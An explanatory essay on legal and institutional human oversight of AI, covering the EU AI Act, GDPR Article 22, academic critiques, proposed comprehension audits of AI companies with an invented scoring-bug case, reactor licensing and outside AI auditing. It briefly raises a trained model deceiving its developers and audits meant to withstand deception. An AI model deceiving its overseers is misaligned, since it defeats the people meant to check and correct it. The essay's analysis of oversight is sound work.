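The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI. They apply to *high-risk* systems, which include programs that rank job applicants, mark exams, assess benefit claims or help doctors diagnose patients. Providers, which develop these systems, have to follow Article 14 on system design. Deployers, which use the systems in their work, have to follow Article 26, which covers the people who oversee them.

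Many uses of AI fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include coding agents that edit an AI company's own software. It includes life and health insurance pricing but not home insurance claims, so the insurers Alder and Birch could both comply without employing any adjusters.

### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some of these measures into the system and tells the deployer which others to take.

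The fourth paragraph of *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | What the provider can supply | What depends on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Instructions, error rates, logs | Knowing what a fault looks like |
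| Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings and training material | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations, confidence scores | Knowledge of the subject |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | An override function | Judging when to use it, and daring to |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop button | Noticing the problem in time |

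These duties all require a provider to design a system that a capable person could oversee. The provider can fulfil them without finding out whether any particular overseer is capable. For example, the rule on automation bias requires only that people can remain aware of the bias. In Skitka's flight experiment, students followed the aid even though they knew it could be wrong.

The last paragraph of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a suspect's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who just agrees with the first adds no protection.

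### Competence and AI literacy

Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating what people can do. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, it requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That covers much of oversight capacity, but the article doesn't define "necessary" or require a test or regular practice. A hospital could reasonably believe that it complies whether it gives its radiologists a one-day course or tests them every quarter.

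Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader and weaker. Since February 2025 it has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. At first they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "support the development" of literacy. Under the new law, employers don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason for the change is that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

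An employer could now meet Article 4 by running a course, even if it found that half the staff had learned nothing from it. The change doesn't affect Article 26, so people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent. The July law also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 26, which gives officials a chance to explain what "necessary competence" means.

### When the high-risk duties apply

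The July law delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, a company with incapable overseers is therefore not yet breaking these rules.

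Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a company starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties won't apply to that program or to the private employers who use it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The law also allows the Commission to limit some duties, including Article 14, for products whose own safety rules give equivalent protection. Machinery is treated separately, under EU machinery rules that must reflect the AI Act's design requirements by August 2028, but the list of provisions to carry over doesn't include Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled robot arm will therefore have to make human oversight possible, but the factory's duty to employ someone competent to oversee it will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

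### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

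The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person to the process whether or not that person contributes anything. European data protection authorities say that token involvement doesn't count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This standard comes closer than anything in Article 14 to testing whether oversight is achieved. But it is hard to enforce, because a rejected applicant can't see how long the loan officer spent on the file.

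Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that a Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft by the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until those talks produce a new law.

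### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examines 41 policies that require people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He argues that the policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the rules expect. The evidence suggests that they mostly can't. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of the system's output don't make them much better at telling the two apart.

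Green's second and more important point is that an oversight rule helps to legitimise a faulty algorithm if a government agency can answer every criticism by pointing to the official who checks the results. The rule also shifts blame from the people who bought and built the system to the official, who may have had no real chance of catching the fault.

The evidence on automation bias and approval fatigue strongly supports Green's first step, though people sometimes notice faults, especially when they know what to look for. The second step depends on whether the agency would have dropped the algorithm without the rule. If so, the rule has done harm. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, removing the rule takes away a weak protection without replacing it.

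Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. For example, a benefits office would have to show that its staff can find wrongly rejected claims while working at the speed the job requires.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts that overseers are unreliable but argues in "Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence" (2023) for building into AI oversight the same distrust that democracies apply to officials. Democracies have always had to give power to fallible people, and they limit the damage by making officials serve fixed terms, give reasons for their decisions, share power and answer to courts. The benefits office could similarly rotate its reviewers, send difficult claims to a panel, publish its reasons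 and let claimants appeal.

These safeguards should work well against reviewers who are careless or biased, but they do less about missing knowledge. If nobody on the panel understands how the software treats irregular income, three people will miss a fault there as easily as one, and a judge who hears the appeal may miss it too. Green's demand for evidence addresses that problem better, and the two proposals are compatible.

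The World Economic Forum article mentioned earlier suggests a more direct approach, requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. The benefits office could give each reviewer 30 past claims, some with wrong recommendations. The reviewer would have to find those, reverse them in a copy of the real software, and get the correct payments to go out. This would test both knowledge and authority, since a reviewer whose changes need a manager's signature would fail even after finding every error. It wouldn't show whether the reviewer would overrule the system with 200 claims waiting.

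### A minimum level of understanding

A legal test needs a pass mark. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose one in principle. They call it the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, and define it as the least a person must understand about a task, in a given field and role, for their oversight to mean anything. A person above the threshold has three abilities:

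- *Verification*, which means testing an output for contradictions and unsupported steps instead of accepting it because it sounds right.
- *Reconstruction*, which means rebuilding the reasoning behind a result, under time pressure and without AI.
- *Boundary awareness*, which means recognising when evidence is missing or a case is too risky, and stopping or passing it on.

Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a doctor who spots every contradiction in a patient's notes but never calls a specialist is below the threshold.

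Lin and colleagues don't require overseers to have full manual skill. In their view, a programmer can forget the exact form of a command, as long as they still know what the program must always do and how it could fail. They say doctors don't need to be able to diagnose patients without AI, but do need to be able to list possible diagnoses and notice contradictions. This lower standard may make little difference in radiology, where doing the task and checking the software are hard to separate.

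Lin and colleagues' boldest claim is that oversight collapses suddenly. They argue that as people hand over more of their reasoning to AI, they understand less, but nobody notices because the AI makes up for it. Then something unusual happens, and people can't cope. The paper illustrates this with a curve that falls past a critical point, but the curve isn't based on data. Lin and colleagues haven't measured anyone's understanding or estimated where the threshold lies in any job. They do suggest how others could test for it, such as having engineers diagnose deliberately inserted faults or doctors review patient charts that contain deliberate errors, both without AI.

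Oversight can fail suddenly even when understanding declines gradually. Suppose a fault does serious damage after 30 minutes, and an engineer who could diagnose it in 20 minutes in January needs 26 in June and 32 in December. The 30-minute deadline sets the threshold, so the engineer still succeeds in June but fails in December. If another fault takes a day to do damage, the same engineer still has ample time to diagnose it.

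Each fault has its own threshold, so a single threshold for a whole job doesn't describe anything real. It can still be useful, like the pass mark in a driving test. Examiners need a pass mark, even though it doesn't sharply divide safe drivers from unsafe ones. An employer could set the threshold by choosing the faults that would do the most harm and working out what it takes to catch them in time.

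Lin and colleagues also say that when people fall below the line, their employer should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone else. The employer shouldn't keep holding them accountable for a system they can't check. This would address Green's complaint about blame, but it doesn't settle who decides when someone has fallen below the line.

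### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit for companies that use AI to build AI. If the people responsible for a piece of work can't show outside auditors that they understand it, anything that depends on that work has to wait.

The auditors first spend time inside the company learning how its systems fit together. They then select *contributions*, which are pieces of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. They choose some for their importance, some because the records suggest that nobody read them, and some at random. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes by hundreds of agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it.

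The auditors study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that the team has no time to cram. The company chooses who attends, but the auditors can call in others who played a material part in the work. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they did it that way and how it could fail. Team members can use AI to find a file or display a chart, but not to answer questions. They also have to say if they learned an answer only after approving the work.

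The required depth of understanding has three tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team reached its decisions | At least one person can answer any question properly |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | At least one person shows good familiarity and due care |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general understands |

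The auditors then grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for filling a less critical gap, such as one left by the departure of a key engineer. A single critical gap results in a failure. The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections, then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a new meeting.

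After a failure, the company can't release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows the auditors that it has closed the gap. The restriction stays in place during an appeal. If a department fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected earlier releases. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a failure. Bodkin and colleagues want a ban on using the results in performance reviews, partly because people who fear punishment have more reason to cheat.

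### An invented audit

The data engineer and the evaluation researcher described earlier each knew half of what was wrong with their company's scoring software. Agents had rebuilt the software over three weeks, and the new version gave the company's latest model a score of 80%. The auditors choose to audit this rebuild because the company will use the score to decide on a release, and because the team approved most of the changes within a minute.

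At the meeting, an auditor asks what a crashed test run looks like in the new records. The engineer says the entry is blank. The auditor asks what the scoring program does with a blank entry, and the researcher says the program skips it. Then the auditor asks what happens to the score if a tenth of the runs crash.

The model attempted 500 tasks. It solved 360, got 90 wrong and crashed on 50. The program left out the crashes and divided 360 by 450 to get 80%. Crashes should count as failures, so the right figure is 360 out of 500, or 72%. After pausing to work it out, both admit they have only just realised this.

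The auditors pass the team on design and fail it on how the software behaves. The overall grade is a failure because the gap changed the main result. The team appeals, arguing that someone understood each part. The board rejects the appeal because, on the day the team approved the work, nobody could have said how a crash affects the score. The model's release is delayed for nine days while the team corrects the program, reruns the tests and explains the new version to the auditors.

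The team could have passed if the researcher had known all along that the program skipped crashed runs, and had chosen to skip them because most crashes came from a faulty test server. The auditors might think that a bad choice and could say so in their recommendations, but the proposed grading rules don't count a scientific misjudgement about results as a failure of understanding.

The audit worked because an auditor thought to ask how two parts of the system fitted together. If the auditors had questioned the engineer only about records and the researcher only about scoring, both would have answered well, and the team would have passed with a wrong score.

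### Whether the audits are worth the cost

No AI company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which two auditors could complete in about three months. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the work of setting up access.

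Rarer failures take more audits to find. If one contribution in four would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if one in 20 would fail, it takes 90. At 45 hours each, 90 audits would take about eight auditors a quarter of full-time work. A big AI company could easily afford them, but might struggle to find eight people who know enough about its research and don't already work for it or a competitor.

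Even after 17 passes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors' questions were too easy. One way to tell would be to include a few people who had read only the agents' summaries, without telling the auditors who they were. If these people passed, the questions would need to be harder.

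The estimate leaves out the largest burden. To pass an audit at any moment, people have to keep up with agents that may write far more than anyone can read. Good documentation and well-chosen tests would help, but some teams would probably have to slow down. The proposal is meant to slow them down, so a better design wouldn't remove this burden. The delay is easiest to justify for work that affects a model's safety and hardest for short-lived experiments.

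### Research that nobody fully understands

Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, so everyone would fail an audit that required it. The third tier therefore holds people only to what the industry in general understands. This is fair to the staff, but it exempts the part of the system where the most worrying faults may be. A team could explain every line of its training software and pass the audit without knowing whether the model it had trained was deceiving them. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and describe the audits as an early warning and a brake rather than a way to make automated research safe.

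The line between the tiers will also be hard to draw. Suppose an agent discovers an odd change to a training program that makes it 10% faster and passes every test, but nobody can say why it works. The team fails the audit if the change counts as software, which it has to understand deeply, but passes if the change counts as part of the model's inner workings. The company will naturally argue for the second classification. Such discoveries are likely to become more common as AI does more of the research, so the audits would either block or exempt more and more useful work.

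A reasonable compromise would be to let a team use something it doesn't understand if the team can say exactly what it has tested, what it hasn't, and how it would notice a failure. This would require less than a full explanation but more than a passing test.

### Who would impose the audits

A company could adopt the audits voluntarily and write the consequences into its safety policy. But if its staff failed an oral exam, managers would have to stop a valuable release while competitors carried on. They might be tempted to choose friendly auditors, or to relax the standard after the first failure.

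Existing outside checks don't test whether AI companies' staff understand their work. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers only whether a company has the right management processes. Both companies have also promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what the staff know. Bodkin and colleagues would start with a voluntary pilot that has no power to stop anything, and eventually want governments to require audits by accredited outsiders. Starting with a pilot makes sense because a law that stopped releases based on an untested exam would be hard to defend in court.

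### Licensed reactor operators

In nuclear power, the law requires operators to prove their ability and keep proving it. In the United States, nobody may operate a commercial reactor's controls without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, except trainees under supervision. Each licence is for a particular plant. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, which includes handling faults in a control room simulator.

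The licence lasts six years, but operators must take another operating test every year and another written exam every two years. Those who work fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must spend at least 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before they can resume their duties. These American rules are more specific than Article 26, which requires "necessary" competence.

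Licensing can fail too. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, but their training had not prepared them for a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light. Exams prepare operators only for the faults that examiners anticipate, and seeded-error tests have the same weakness.

Licences are harder to use for AI oversight than for reactor operation, for two reasons. Engineers understand reactor physics well, so examiners know the right answers, which is less often the case with AI. Reactors also change slowly, so an operator who passed in March still knows the plant in September, while an AI company may replace its main model several times in that period. A licence for one model would therefore soon be out of date, and a general licence to oversee AI would be far too broad.

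The best parts of the airline rules to copy are probably the simulator and the practice requirement, for jobs where the task is stable even though the software changes. Finding a tumour on a scan, for example, is much the same task after a software update. Radiologists could be required to read a set number of scans unaided each quarter, with supervised work for those who fall behind. In AI research the work itself keeps changing, so it is better to examine people on what they approved last month, as comprehension audits do.

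### What outside auditors can see

Auditors and officials outside the company need oversight capacity too, and theirs depends heavily on access. The invented scoring fault shows how much.

| What the outsider has | Could they find that crashed runs don't count? |
|---|---|
| The published score of 80% | No |
| Use of the finished model | Perhaps, if they rerun all 500 tasks and get 72% |
| The scoring code and raw results | Yes, if they look at the right files |
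| The right to question the staff as well | Yes, and they would learn whether anyone knew |

Even the most skilled auditor can't find the fault from the first row, but someone with much less skill might find it from the last row.

Miles Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The first gives limited assurance from a fixed-length audit, and the fourth gives very high assurance from continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. According to a summary by Bodkin and colleagues, from the second level up, outside auditors have deep access for months and can interview staff about how things work in practice. These interviews concern the company's processes, so an auditor might ask who has to approve a training run but wouldn't necessarily ask whether that person understood the last run. Adding that question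 would take fairly little effort, since the auditors would already be interviewing staff.

Access to information and permission to publish it are separate, as METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a correction that an outsider could not have made from published figures.

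METR could check Anthropic's claims, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence before publication, so readers can do little to check METR's. A legislator who doubted the estimate could not redo it.

The assessment still has value even though readers can't see the redacted evidence, just as investors rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices behind a company's accounts. But the law requires financial audits, professional bodies set the standards, and an auditor who signs false accounts can face a lawsuit or lose their licence. METR's work has no comparable legal requirement, standards or penalties, and depends on AI companies agreeing to give it access. If Anthropic gave the redacted evidence to a second independent group or a government body, readers would have a better reason to trust the result, and nothing would be revealed to competitors.

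METR also can't make a company act on what it finds. The European Commission's AI Office can, however, demand information from the providers it supervises, inspect their premises and fine them under the European Union's amending regulation. To know what to demand, it will need technical expertise, and the same law says that the Commission should give it enough permanent staff with in-depth knowledge of the technology. Without that knowledge, an inspector could look through the scoring company's files and not think to ask about crashed runs.
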